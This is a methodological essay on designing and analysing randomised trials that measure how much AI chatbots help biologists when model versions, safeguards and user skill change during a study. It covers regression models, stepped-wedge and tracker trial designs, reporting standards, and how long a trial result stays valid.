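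Daily testing at the 5% significance level would also produce about nine false alarms over 183 checks, even if nothing changed. If the team acts only when two consecutive checks are significant at the 1% level, the chance of any false alarm during the study falls to about 2%. The 2% figure assumes that the checks are independent, which is only roughly true when they share the same reference answers.

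Researchers should ask the company's permission before they begin. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Losing API access would harm a study more than most updates would.

### Rules for an update or a retirement

The protocol should state in advance what the researchers will do if the model changes. Otherwise they could analyse the data several ways and report the most striking result. Three independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 14% chance of producing at least one.

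After a version change, the team can continue, split the analysis or restart. Continuing keeps all the data but gives an average over versions. Splitting adds a separate estimate for each period, and if the periods are equal, each confidence interval is about 40% wider than the one for the whole trial. Restarting gives a result for the new version alone but discards the data collected so far. In a 26-week trial with steady enrolment, that is 15% of the planned data after week 4 and 77% after week 20.

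Abraham and Bucknall suggest triggers that regulators could use. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a classifier would require disclosure. The rules below adapt these triggers for a study with one pinned model. The thresholds are invented, and a real team would base its own on pilot data.

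| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The company announces a change outside the weights, but the test prompts show no difference | Continue and record the date |
| The test prompts show a lasting change, but scores on practice tasks move by less than 10 points | Continue, and repeat the analysis without the affected period as a check |
| Those scores move by 10 points or more, or over 10% of research questions get a different type of outcome | Split the analysis at that date |
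| The model will retire before a quarter of participants have finished | Restart with a replacement named in the protocol |
| The model will retire later than that | Move remaining participants to the replacement between tasks, and split the analysis |

A threshold has to be larger than the change in score that chance alone can cause. If the team grades 200 answers before the version change and 200 after it, that can be about 9 points.

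Someone who can't see the results for each arm should apply the rules. Even after a split, the main analysis should keep every participant in the arm they started in, and the version log can be used in a statistical model of calendar time. A study of whatever version is current needs fewer rules, because updates are part of its treatment. It still needs a rule for losing the whole product, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

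### Testing a protocol instead of a product

Some of these difficulties disappear if the study tests a way of working with AI and allows the model to change. The protocol might require biologists to write their own plan before consulting the AI, give it the raw data instead of a summary, and verify any advice that would waste a day in the laboratory if wrong. Some surgical trials similarly specify the operation and the surgeon's minimum experience, but not the individual surgeon.

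The argument for studying a working protocol is that it can outlast many models, much as Harrison and colleagues expect a tutor's teaching aims to outlast its software. The comparison is also more robust to version changes. If both arms use the current AI and only one follows the protocol, every update reaches both arms, and the difference between them is the effect of the protocol. This design doesn't measure the uplift from AI, because neither arm works without it.

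A protocol that helps people use one model can be harmful with another. Suppose that checking a piece of advice takes half an hour and always catches an error that would otherwise waste ten hours. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves half an hour on average. If a newer model is wrong only 2% of the time, checking loses 18 minutes on average. Instructions for a chatbot may also make little sense for an agent that plans and runs a whole analysis by itself.

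Testing a protocol is well suited to a laboratory deciding how to train its staff, but poorly suited to a government deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. The protocol should also state which models qualify, for example by setting a minimum score on practice tasks and a maximum share of blocked questions. Without such limits, the protocol could cover almost any AI, and researchers could report results from very different models as if they came from the same intervention.

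## Modelling calendar time in the analysis

When both arms work through the same weeks, changes that affect them equally cancel out. If graders who mark experimental plans out of 100 become stricter in March and take 5 points off every plan, the AI arm's average might fall from 60 to 55 and the control arm's from 50 to 45, but the difference would still be 10 points.

Researchers also need to collect data from the arms in the same proportions over time. In the earlier example of uneven recruitment, Helix appeared to reduce the time taken by 34%, although its two versions reduced it by 10% and 30%. Comparing the arms separately before and after the update recovers the 10% and 30%, which the analyst can then average using the weights the protocol specifies. A regression with a term for each calendar period makes the same kind of comparison across many periods.

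Changes that affect both arms cancel out of the comparison only if they are equal on the scale of the analysis. Suppose new equipment cuts the time for a task by 25% in both arms, from 40 hours to 30 in the control arm and from 36 to 27 in the AI arm. The AI saves 10% of the time both before and after the change, but the saving in hours falls from 4 to 3, so an analyst working in hours might conclude that the AI had become less useful. Analysing the logarithm of the time avoids this, because equal percentage changes cancel on that scale.

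Influences that affect only one arm, such as a new version of the AI or growing practice with it, do not cancel out when the arms are compared, whatever the scale, so the analysis needs separate terms for them.

### A regression for versions and practice

For a trial in which each participant stays in one arm, a suitable regression is

Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βⱼ + Aᵢ × [Σ θₖVₖⱼ + λ(Eᵢⱼ)] + εᵢⱼ

- Yᵢⱼ is the score of participant i in calendar period j.
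- αᵢ is the participant effect: the score to expect from participant i without AI in the first period.
- βⱼ is the period effect: the change since the first period that both arms share, such as stricter grading.
- Aᵢ is 1 if participant i is in the AI arm and 0 if not.
- Vₖⱼ is 1 if version k was the newest one available to the AI arm in period j, and 0 if not. The version log supplies the dates.
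- θₖ is the effect of version k on someone who has just received access, and Σ adds up over the versions.
- Eᵢⱼ is the number of months since participant i received access, and λ(Eᵢⱼ) is the extra benefit from that much practice. λ(0) is zero.
- εᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score, including luck.

For control participants, the bracket drops out because Aᵢ is 0. For the AI arm, the sum reduces to the effect of the current version because the other Vs are 0.

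*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a simpler regression of this kind to estimate uplift. Evaluators worked on scientific papers either by hand or with an AI agent, and the regression models the logarithm of the time taken as a function of the condition, the evaluator and the scientific paper. Working by hand took an estimated 2.11 times as long as working with the agent, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.8. The regression has no term for the AI version or the date.

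The model has a separate, unrestricted effect for each evaluator, which works only if people take part in both conditions. When everyone stays in one arm, unrestricted participant effects would absorb the benefit of the AI, because a participant who did well with it might simply be good at the task. The usual solution is to treat the participant effects (the αs) as random draws from a normal distribution, so that the analysis can compare different people. Random assignment justifies this comparison because the arms then differ in average ability only by chance. *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) uses the same approach for whole counties.

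Slow workers are more likely to still be working on a long task when version B arrives, so an analyst who classified tasks by finishing date would wrongly attribute their slowness to version B. Classifying each task by the version available on its scheduled start date avoids this.

### Why participants should start on different dates

Suppose version A adds 10 points to a participant's score, version B adds 20, and three months' practice adds another 6. Version B replaces version A at the start of month 4. The table shows the difference between the AI arm and the control arm for two batches of participants. It ignores chance and any practice effect within a batch's first three months.

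| | Months 1–3, version A | Months 4–6, version B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, starting in month 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Batch 2, starting in month 4 | — | 20 |

With only the first batch, the analyst can't tell what caused the 16-point rise. Either version B or practice could account for all of it, because everyone who used version B had also practised for three months. Adding more participants to the same batch would not help. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) explain in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that calendar time and exposure time (the time since treatment began) are the same when everyone starts together.

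The second batch separates the version effect from the practice effect. Its members are new to the AI but use version B, so comparing their results with the first batch's results in its early months gives a version effect of 20 − 10 = 10 points. Comparing the two batches in months 4 to 6, when both used version B, gives a practice effect of 26 − 20 = 6 points.

An analyst could also estimate version B's effect from a single batch by assuming that practice adds the same amount every month and attributing any sudden jump in month 4 to the new version. But people may improve in jumps, or take weeks to find out what a new version does well, and the analyst could not tell from one batch whether either had happened.

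The two-batch comparison needs a separate control arm and separate period effects for each batch, because control participants also get better at the tasks. The batches must also be alike. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015), a paper on testing health apps that change during a trial, recommends checking whether later recruits differ from earlier ones and adjusting for any difference. If busy biologists agreed to it, recruiting everyone at the outset and randomising their start dates would be better still.

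Outside experience is harder to deal with. A biologist who joins in month 4 may have spent the previous three months using a chatbot at work, and so may have more experience with AI than the first batch had in month 1. Researchers can ask about earlier use, but they can't make the batches equally experienced.

The regression also assumes that practice helps as much with version B as with version A. *How to achieve model-robust inference in stepped wedge trials with model-based methods?* (2024) describes a "saturated" model, in which the effect can differ for every combination of calendar period and time since the start. The two batches can't support this model because nobody in the table used version A after three months' practice. A third batch that started three months before the first would provide that data.

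### Availability instead of choice

V depends on when a version became available, not on which version a participant chose. Comparing people who switch with those who don't can exaggerate a new version's benefit, as the earlier example of the adept participants showed. It can also understate the benefit if biologists try the new version mainly when they are stuck, because the version will then be associated with the hardest problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns more generally that differences in motivation between adopters and others can look like an effect of AI.

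The relevant release date is the first day participants could use the version. This may be later than the public release, as it was for Claude Opus 4.1 in the 2025 laboratory trial. If a company staggers access for reasons unrelated to skill or motivation, each person can have a separate date. If participants can get early access by buying a subscription, the analyst should use one date for everyone.

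The resulting θ measures the benefit of being offered version B, including for people who ignored it. To estimate the benefit for those who switched, the analyst can divide the change in the average effect by the share who switched. In the adept participants example, the average saving rose from 10 to 20 points and half of the participants switched, which gives the correct benefit for switchers of 10 / 0.5 = 20 points. This works only if the release made no difference to those who kept version A and practice did not cause part of the rise. It would fail if the company changed the safeguards on both versions on the day of the release.

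### How many participants it takes

Consider a trial with 60 people, 30 in each arm, whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. If each person provides one score, the standard error of the overall effect is

30 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 7.7 points

Now suppose that half of each arm took part under version A and half under version B. Each version's effect is a difference between two groups of 15, so the difference between the versions involves four such groups, and its standard error is

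30 × √(1/15 + 1/15 + 1/15 + 1/15) = 15.5 points

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Quantity | Participants | Standard error | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | 60 | 7.7 | 22 points |
| Difference between versions | 60 | 15.5 | 43 points |
| Difference between versions | 240 | 7.7 | 22 points |
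| Difference between versions | 960 | 3.9 | 11 points |

A difference between the effects of two model versions is an interaction. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect itself. An interaction half as large takes 16 times as many (*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2023). In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, halving an interaction from 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations also quadruples the total sample, from 2,656 to 10,624.

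These calculations assume the version changes halfway through data collection. If version B arrives after the team has collected 80% of the data, the standard error of the difference rises from 15.5 to 19.4 points. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold, p < 0.005, for new claims about AI's impact, which would increase the number of people needed from the 240 in the table to about 400.

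A small study of experts can't estimate the effect of a version change precisely and also separate it from the effect of practice. Measuring the same 60 people under both versions cancels stable differences in ability, so if a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the version difference falls to 7.7 points. But if everyone started on the same day, that difference combines the effects of version and practice. Splitting the same 60 people into the two batches described above separates the two effects but brings the standard error back to about 15.5 points.

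Mohr and colleagues point out that a change in the software usually shows up more clearly in usage data than in final outcomes. A trial of 60 biologists might well show that they consulted version B more often, but not show whether it improved their plans. Mohr and colleagues also suggest a much looser standard, p < 0.50, for choosing between two versions of an app within a trial. That is reasonable for a team that must pick one and has no strong preference, but it would be a very poor basis for telling a regulator that version B gives more uplift.

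### Partial pooling across versions

When a study spans many versions, each may have too few participants for a useful estimate. Treating them as one version hides the differences, while analysing them separately gives very wide intervals. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the analyst moves each version's estimate towards the average for all versions. The less precise the estimate, the further it moves:

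pooled estimate = w × (the version's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average over versions)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the version's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across versions. Hong and colleagues used the same idea for the five tasks in their laboratory trial.

Suppose a study covers four versions with 15 people in each arm under each version, so the standard error s of each version's estimated effect is about 11 points. The newest version has an estimated effect of 35 points, and the average across versions is 20. If the true effects differ little between versions, with a standard deviation τ of 5 points, the newest version's own estimate gets a weight w of 0.17 and its pooled estimate is 22.6 points. If they differ a lot, with a τ of 20, w is 0.77 and the pooled estimate is 31.5. When τ really is 5, pooling narrows the 95% interval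 for each version from about ±21 points to about ±13.

Pooling therefore helps most when there are many similar versions with little data each. With two or three versions, the data provide almost no information about τ, so the analyst has to choose it from other evidence and show how the result changes with different values.

Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst had no reason to expect any version to be better or worse than the rest. That is doubtful for AI because newer models are usually better. The newest version also often has the least data, so ordinary pooling would move its estimate furthest towards those of the older versions, and a safety team could miss a real jump in uplift.

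One solution is to pool towards a trend instead of a single average. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) fits such a trend to experiments with professionals who used different models, and estimates that a model released a year later cuts task time by about 8%. The p-value of about 0.04 implies a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 15%. A trend uses scarce data efficiently, but it assumes steady progress, so if a stricter classifier suddenly blocks most questions about viruses, the analyst should treat the restricted version separately.

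### Stepped-wedge trials

Medical researchers have dealt with related problems for decades, including in stepped-wedge trials, where every hospital or district begins without the treatment and groups start it at different, randomly chosen times until all have it. Hussey and Hughes describe a plan to introduce a new way of treating the sexual partners of infected patients in 24 health districts in Washington state, adding six districts every six months.

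In a stepped-wedge trial, untreated results come mostly from the early months and treated results from the later ones. Hussey and Hughes show that leaving calendar time out of the analysis generally biases the estimate. For example, if scores rise by 2 points each period in a five-period trial for reasons unrelated to the treatment, comparing each district's average score before and after treatment starts would overstate the effect by 5 points. Including period effects in the model removes this error, and also removes it in an uplift study whose arms recruit at different rates.

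Uplift studies can borrow the randomised start dates of stepped-wedge trials, but they should not treat everyone by the end. Once no controls remain, the effect of the treatment can't be separated from the effect of the period. Hussey and Hughes estimate a single treatment effect for the whole trial, and Lee and colleagues calculate how much weight each period gets in that estimate if the true effect varies over calendar time. In a ten-period trial, the fifth period gets two and a half times the weight of the second, and the tenth gets none. In an uplift study, participants use the newest model in the last period, so the control arm should continue to the end.

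Modelling a treatment effect on the wrong time scale can be worse than ignoring how it varies over time. Lee and colleagues simulated a stepped-wedge trial in which the treatment did nothing at first and then grew more effective with practice, for an average benefit of 2.8. A model that let the effect vary only with calendar time gave a negative estimate on average, although the true effect was never negative. The sign was also reversed when the effect varied with calendar time but the model let it vary only with time since treatment began. They advise deciding in advance which kind of variation to expect, but they did not study trials with both kinds, and an uplift study is likely to have both. A trial with a control arm in every batch is safer because the analyst can first compare the arms within each batch and month.

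### Platform trials

All the treatments in a platform trial share one control arm. When a treatment joins late, the participants already randomised to the control arm are its "non-concurrent controls". Their results add data, which helps when eligible participants are scarce, as trained biologists are, but conditions may have changed since those participants were randomised.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, examine a regression that uses an older treatment as a bridge. If the older treatment runs in both periods, its results show how much scores have changed, and the regression adjusts the early controls accordingly. When the older treatment and the control arm recruit equal numbers in both periods, the estimate for the new treatment is

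(new − control, now) + 0.25 × [(old − control, before) − (old − control, now)]

The early controls reduce the variance of the estimated control average by 25%, as much as adding a third more controls in the later period would.

The method assumes that time affects all arms equally. Suppose the old treatment is version A, pinned for the whole study, and practice increases its lead over the control arm from 10 points to 18. The formula then adds 0.25 × (10 − 18), so it underestimates version B's effect by 2 points. Bofill Roig and colleagues simulated trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that unequal trends raised the false-positive rate from the intended 2.5% to more than 10% in some cases. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022) note in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* that two alternative methods also use all the arms to estimate the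 time trend.

In an uplift study, early controls can help to estimate version B's effect only if some participants keep version A after version B arrives, which links the two periods. If version B replaces version A for everyone, early controls can help to estimate version A's effect but not version B's.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes another way to use old data, for AI that identifies high-risk patients. Researchers check whether the old and updated models classify each patient the same way. They reuse earlier trial results where the classifications match and recruit new patients where they differ. This suits a model that gives one classification per patient, but it would be hard to apply to biologists using a chatbot, because two versions rarely give the same answer and each answer influences the next question.

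### Tracker trials

The closest medical precedent is the "tracker trial", which *Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) proposed for treatments that change while researchers are studying them. Its main example was the repair of a weakened section of the aorta with a fabric tube held open by a stent. The devices were changing almost monthly, but if researchers had waited for the technology to settle, surgeons might have made up their minds and refused to randomise patients.

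A tracker trial starts early, randomises patients between standard treatment and whichever new devices surgeons consider reasonable, and adds or drops devices as practice changes. It has no fixed end date or sample size. Much like partial pooling, the analysis uses "family resemblances" between devices, so results for one metal device give some information about other metal devices. In an uplift study, a family might be models from one company or models with the same safeguards.

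The early start, the adaptable protocol and the pooling all suit AI, but AI versions are harder to compare than devices. Lilford and colleagues accept that most comparisons between new devices will be observational, since each surgeon uses only a few of them. But several devices are in use during the same months, while one AI version often replaces another, so differences between versions can also reflect the date and how much practice users have had.

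The results are also less useful for choosing between versions. If a tracker trial shows that an older device works better, surgeons can go back to it, but an AI company may have already retired the model version that worked better for biologists.

Standard treatment can become obsolete during a tracker trial, and Lilford and colleagues expect a successful trial to gradually become a comparison between new treatments. The same could happen in an uplift study if biologists refused to work without AI, as some software developers did when METR recruited for its second trial.

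## Stating how long a result holds

A trial that ended in August 2025 is still evidence about the summer of 2025, but people usually want to use it to decide something about the present. They therefore need to know its validity window, the period and conditions for which they can rely on the estimate without new evidence. The main reporting standards for AI studies cover versions and dates fairly well, but none requires an expiry date.

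### What the standards require

Medical journals widely endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items for trials of AI, known as CONSORT-AI. One of these is the version of the algorithm. In explaining this item, they write that researchers should also report whether the version changed during the trial, what changed and why. They give no advice on how to analyse such a trial. They left out AI that keeps learning from new data because health care had no tangible examples yet. CONSORT-AI supplements the 2010 edition of CONSORT, and a new edition of CONSORT came out in 2025.

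The closest standard for biology is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written for AI companies that publish results on chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a company should name the exact versions it tested, explain how they differ from the one it released, and list the safeguards active during the tests. Version 1 of STREAM was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent company reports with it.

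STREAM also comes closest to setting an expiry date. It says companies should predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If anyone will be able to download the model, the prediction should also cover the next 12 to 24 months. But even if the model performs better, a biologist using it might not. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for uplift studies and warn that meeting version 1 of STREAM is not sufficient for such studies.

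CHART is a 12-item checklist for studies that test the health advice chatbots give. The CHART Collaborative developed it in consultation with 531 people, according to *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025). Researchers who follow the *CHART Checklist* report each model's name, version identifier and release date. One completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, shows how hard this can be with a chat application. It gives the exact dates of 450 chat sessions, 12 to 18 June 2025, but lists one of the five chatbots as "Copilot (version not specified)". Another entry is "ChatGPT-4o", a name that had covered several versions over the previous year. The session dates make up for much of this missing detail because the study lasted only a week, but they would not if it had lasted six months.

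Secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave out the model version, even in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), an industry proposal for sharing results on AI and biological risk, puts the models tested in the public tier and reserves a model's specific weaknesses for private disclosure. If the dates on which a safeguard was off would help an attacker, researchers can give them to a government AI security institute, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for other sensitive details.

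### Coverage dates in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Financial accounts state the date to which they apply, and some AI companies have begun to do the same. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The report it published on 14 August 2026 covers only the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

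Two changes that mattered to biologists happened within that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, nine days after the coverage date, and the company narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August. A reader who knows the coverage date can tell that both changes came after it. Without that date, the reader would have to rely on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes Risk Reports as covering the models' safety "at the time of publication".

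Anthropic also has a way to extend an assessment to models released after the coverage date. According to hugobowne's summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, the company must publish a discussion of how this affects the risks. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Uplift researchers could use the same rule, but they would need to define "significantly" in advance. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September, although the new model had scored about twice as high on scientific research tasks.

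Even when a result has a coverage date, new facts about the covered period can change it later. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, so the gap was still open when the company published its first Risk Report in February 2026. A statement of validity should include a dated list of corrections, like the one at the front of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), so that readers can see when such facts have changed the result.

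For a trial, the natural coverage dates are those of the first and last sessions. The validity window should start from the last session. If it started on the publication date, a result that took a year to publish would appear valid for a year longer.

### Calculating a window

The length of the window depends on how far the effect can move before a decision changes, and on how fast it is moving:

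window = margin / rate of change

Suppose a government will require stricter safeguards once AI saves specialists 30% of their time on a task, and a trial finds a saving of 20%. The margin is 10 percentage points. If the saving grows by 2 points a month, the result supports keeping the current safeguards for five months.

How long a result holds also depends on the direction of change. If the trial had found a saving of 40%, the government would already have acted, and better AI would only strengthen the case for its decision. That result would expire if the saving fell, for example because a company tightened its safeguards.

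The trial's own uncertainty reduces the margin. In the post for METR about the 2025 laboratory trial, Luca Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. The trial's estimate was −1.4 points, which leaves a margin of 16.4 points. But the 95% interval extends to 6.9 points, so a cautious reader would count on a margin of only 8.1.

Choosing the threshold is harder than subtracting from it. In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would change if a repeat of the trial had various results. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if a quarter of the people with AI completed the core tasks and 5% of the others did. It rose to 1.3% if half of the people with AI succeeded. These figures don't establish when a government should act, so the decision-maker has to choose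 a threshold, preferably before seeing the result.

### An example from software

Estimating the rate of change requires at least two comparable trials. The best available pair is METR's, although missing tasks and developers make the second trial unreliable. AI increased the time developers took by 19% in the first trial and cut it by 18% for returning developers in the second, a difference of 37 percentage points.

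The time between the trials is uncertain because METR didn't give an end date for the second trial's data. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, so its midpoint was in mid-April. The second began in August 2025, and METR reported on it in early 2026. If its data run to early February, its midpoint is in early November, roughly seven months after the first trial's.

Each trial's standard error is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92, which gives 9.4 points for the first trial and 12.0 for the second. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference is

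37 ± 1.96 × √(9.4² + 12.0²) = 37 ± 30

or from 7 to 67 points. Over seven months, that is between 1 and 10 points a month. A 10-point margin would therefore last between one month and ten, with a central estimate of just under two.

Even this wide range depends on which developers are compared. AI cut the time by 4% for the newly recruited developers in the second trial. Comparing them with the first trial gives a difference of 23 points, with an interval from about 1 to 45, so the same margin would last between seven weeks and six years. If the interval for the rate included zero, the window would have no upper limit. For a safety decision, it makes sense to use the short end of the range, but a result that lasts only a month or two will usually expire before anyone can publish it. The decision-maker then needs a larger margin or a faster source of evidence.

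These figures illustrate the method and are not a rule for biologists. Ten developers were in both trials, so the estimates are not fully independent. The intervals also leave out the error from missing tasks, which METR thinks made the second trial understate the benefit of AI. If so, the true rate was faster. Two trials can't show whether the change was steady or came in a jump when a particular model or coding agent appeared.

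Laboratory work also differs from programming. An AI agent can write, run and correct code within minutes, but cells take days to grow. Biologists face safeguards that developers mostly don't, and a stricter classifier could make the rate negative for a while. A percentage point of time saved on a programming task also has no fixed relation to a percentage point of success in the laboratory.

Nobody has measured how fast wet-lab uplift changes, because nobody has repeated the 2025 trial. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what repeats would find. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If success rose by that one point a year and the control arm's rate stayed the same, the cautious margin of 8.1 points would last about eight years. But before the result came out, the same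 panel had expected 27% of the AI arm to succeed, and only 5.2% did. That 22-point error is more than twice the margin, so these forecasts are a poor basis for an eight-year window.

### Events that end a window early

A window calculated in months assumes that conditions change gradually. Some events should end it at once, whatever the date.

| Event | Example | How researchers could notice |
|---|---|---|
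| A much better model | It corrects advice that misled participants | Replay of the trial's questions |
| Looser safeguards | The model starts answering virology questions it used to pass to a weaker one | Daily test prompts from the field |
| Better tools | A new product reads instrument files and checks each step | Product announcements, reports from laboratories |
| More skilled users | New recruits upload images and raw data without being told | A short practice task, repeated with each batch |
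| A changed control condition | Search engines add AI answers | Logs and surveys from the control arm |

A new model should end the window only if it is clearly better at the task. For example, SecureBio's biology scores for GPT-6.2 Astra were close to those for GPT-6 Astra, so the release alone would be a weak reason to discard a result. A replay can give early warning, since it costs little and can be ready within days of a release. If the new model gives much better answers, researchers should stop treating the old estimate as current, even though they can't yet tell how much uplift has changed.

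Even if a study keeps a model on its own computers so that the weights never change, its result can go out of date as a guide to what people can do with that model, because tools improve and users become more skilled. In the post for METR, Righetti says that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other companies could take months to build useful tools on top of a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that people very often find new ways to improve a model's performance after its release.

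A change in the control condition can make uplift fall even when people with AI succeed more often. If the success rate rises from 10% to 25% in the control arm and from 30% to 40% in the AI arm, uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. A government worried about how many people can do something dangerous should pay more attention to the AI arm's rise from 30% to 40% than to the fall in uplift.

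### What lasts longer

The performance of people without AI goes out of date more slowly than uplift does. McCaslin and colleagues recommend comparing benchmark scores with human performance partly because it changes less than the scores of the latest models. In the 2025 trial, the success rate without AI was 6.6% (95% interval about 3% to 14%). This result was useful in itself because, as Righetti writes for METR, novices' unaided ability had been a major point of disagreement. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median virologist had expected 30%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) 8%.

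Even the control arm's 6.6% will become outdated. The Active Site team had to block AI summaries in search engines to measure it, and novices who have already learned some biology from a chatbot bring that knowledge to the control arm. Researchers can use the 6.6% to choose tasks and sample sizes for later trials, or to check whether a new control arm looks unusual. It should not replace a new control arm, because any difference between 2025 novices and 2027 novices would then count as an effect of AI.

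Findings about the tasks should also last. Novices in the AI arm often chose the wrong materials for molecular cloning, and they could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully. A better model might help novices choose materials, but it would not make cells grow faster. The trial's broader lesson, that high benchmark scores do not guarantee success in the lab, will still hold after the models tested are replaced.

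### A statement for the 2025 laboratory trial

Applied to the trial by Hong and colleagues, these principles produce a statement like this one:

From 26 June to 22 August 2025, Active Site compared 77 novices who had AI chatbots and the internet with 76 who had only the internet. Chatbot access changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). Participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last 5, but the published record does not show whether participants lost access to any earlier model. The estimate applies to people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience who work alone, for up to 156 hours, with materials supplied, and not to trained biologists. It can be used as evidence about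 current AI until 22 February 2026, or until an earlier date if a newer model corrects most of the harmful advice in a replay, a new tool guides people through work at the bench, or newcomers become much better at using chatbots. After that, the internet-only group's success rate of 6.6% (95% interval 3% to 14%) can still inform the design of later trials, for people who have neither chatbots nor AI search summaries.

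The six-month limit is a convention, since no one has measured a rate from which to calculate one. It would have expired in the month the paper came out. The replay by Rodriguez and colleagues supports a limit this short, because they found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts.

This statement does not include looser safeguards among its events because Hong and colleagues describe the trial's models as running without safety classifiers. However, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. If any models kept theirs, a later change to those safeguards could affect how long the result holds, so the statement should list the safeguards for each model.

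### Whether to run a trial twice a year

A six-month window fits Righetti's proposal, in the post for METR, to run trials perhaps twice a year. At the 2025 trial's cost of $1.9 million, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year. Righetti considers a single trial comparable in cost to leading biology benchmarks, and puts LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million. A benchmark can be rerun on every new model, but models beat most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark may also provide useful evidence for only a short time. AI companies could share the cost of the trials, or government institutes could run them.

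Staff may be harder to find than money. Righetti thinks the main barrier is a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operations. Later trials should go faster because the tasks and procedures already exist. But at the original pace of more than a year per trial, running two trials a year would require at least two full teams working in parallel. A series on trained biologists would be harder still, partly because success in original research is more difficult to define.

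Two trials a year would not measure the change from one to the next very precisely. The 2025 trial's interval implies a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the difference between two such trials would have a standard error of about 6.1 points. The true change would have to be around 17 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. The series could show a useful trend after two or three years and could detect a sudden large jump, but it would often miss a rise of 5 or 10 points within six months.

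Publishing quickly matters as much as running trials often. The 2025 trial's results came out about six months after its last session. If trials ran twice a year with the same delay, each result would come out as the next trial was finishing. A team could instead publish the main comparison and the dates it covers within a few weeks, and the detailed analysis later.

Righetti limits the proposal to decisions that companies can meaningfully reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model gives too much help, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The company can't take back what users have already learned, so even these decisions are only partly reversible. Still, for hosted models, $3.8 million a year seems a reasonable price for regular evidence about what people can actually do.

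The case is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. The company can't recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed, so the evidence has to hold for as long as people use the model, including with tools that don't exist yet. If uplift rose by one point a month as those tools improved, a 10-point margin would be gone in 10 months. A trial of such a model should therefore take place before release, use the best tools available, and leave a much larger margin than a trial of a hosted model.

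Safeguards for hosted models also take time to build. Righetti estimates that recent classifiers against chemical and biological misuse took teams of engineers months to develop, and recommends that companies have such safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. A company that started building them only after a worrying result could spend most of the six months until the next trial without adequate protection.
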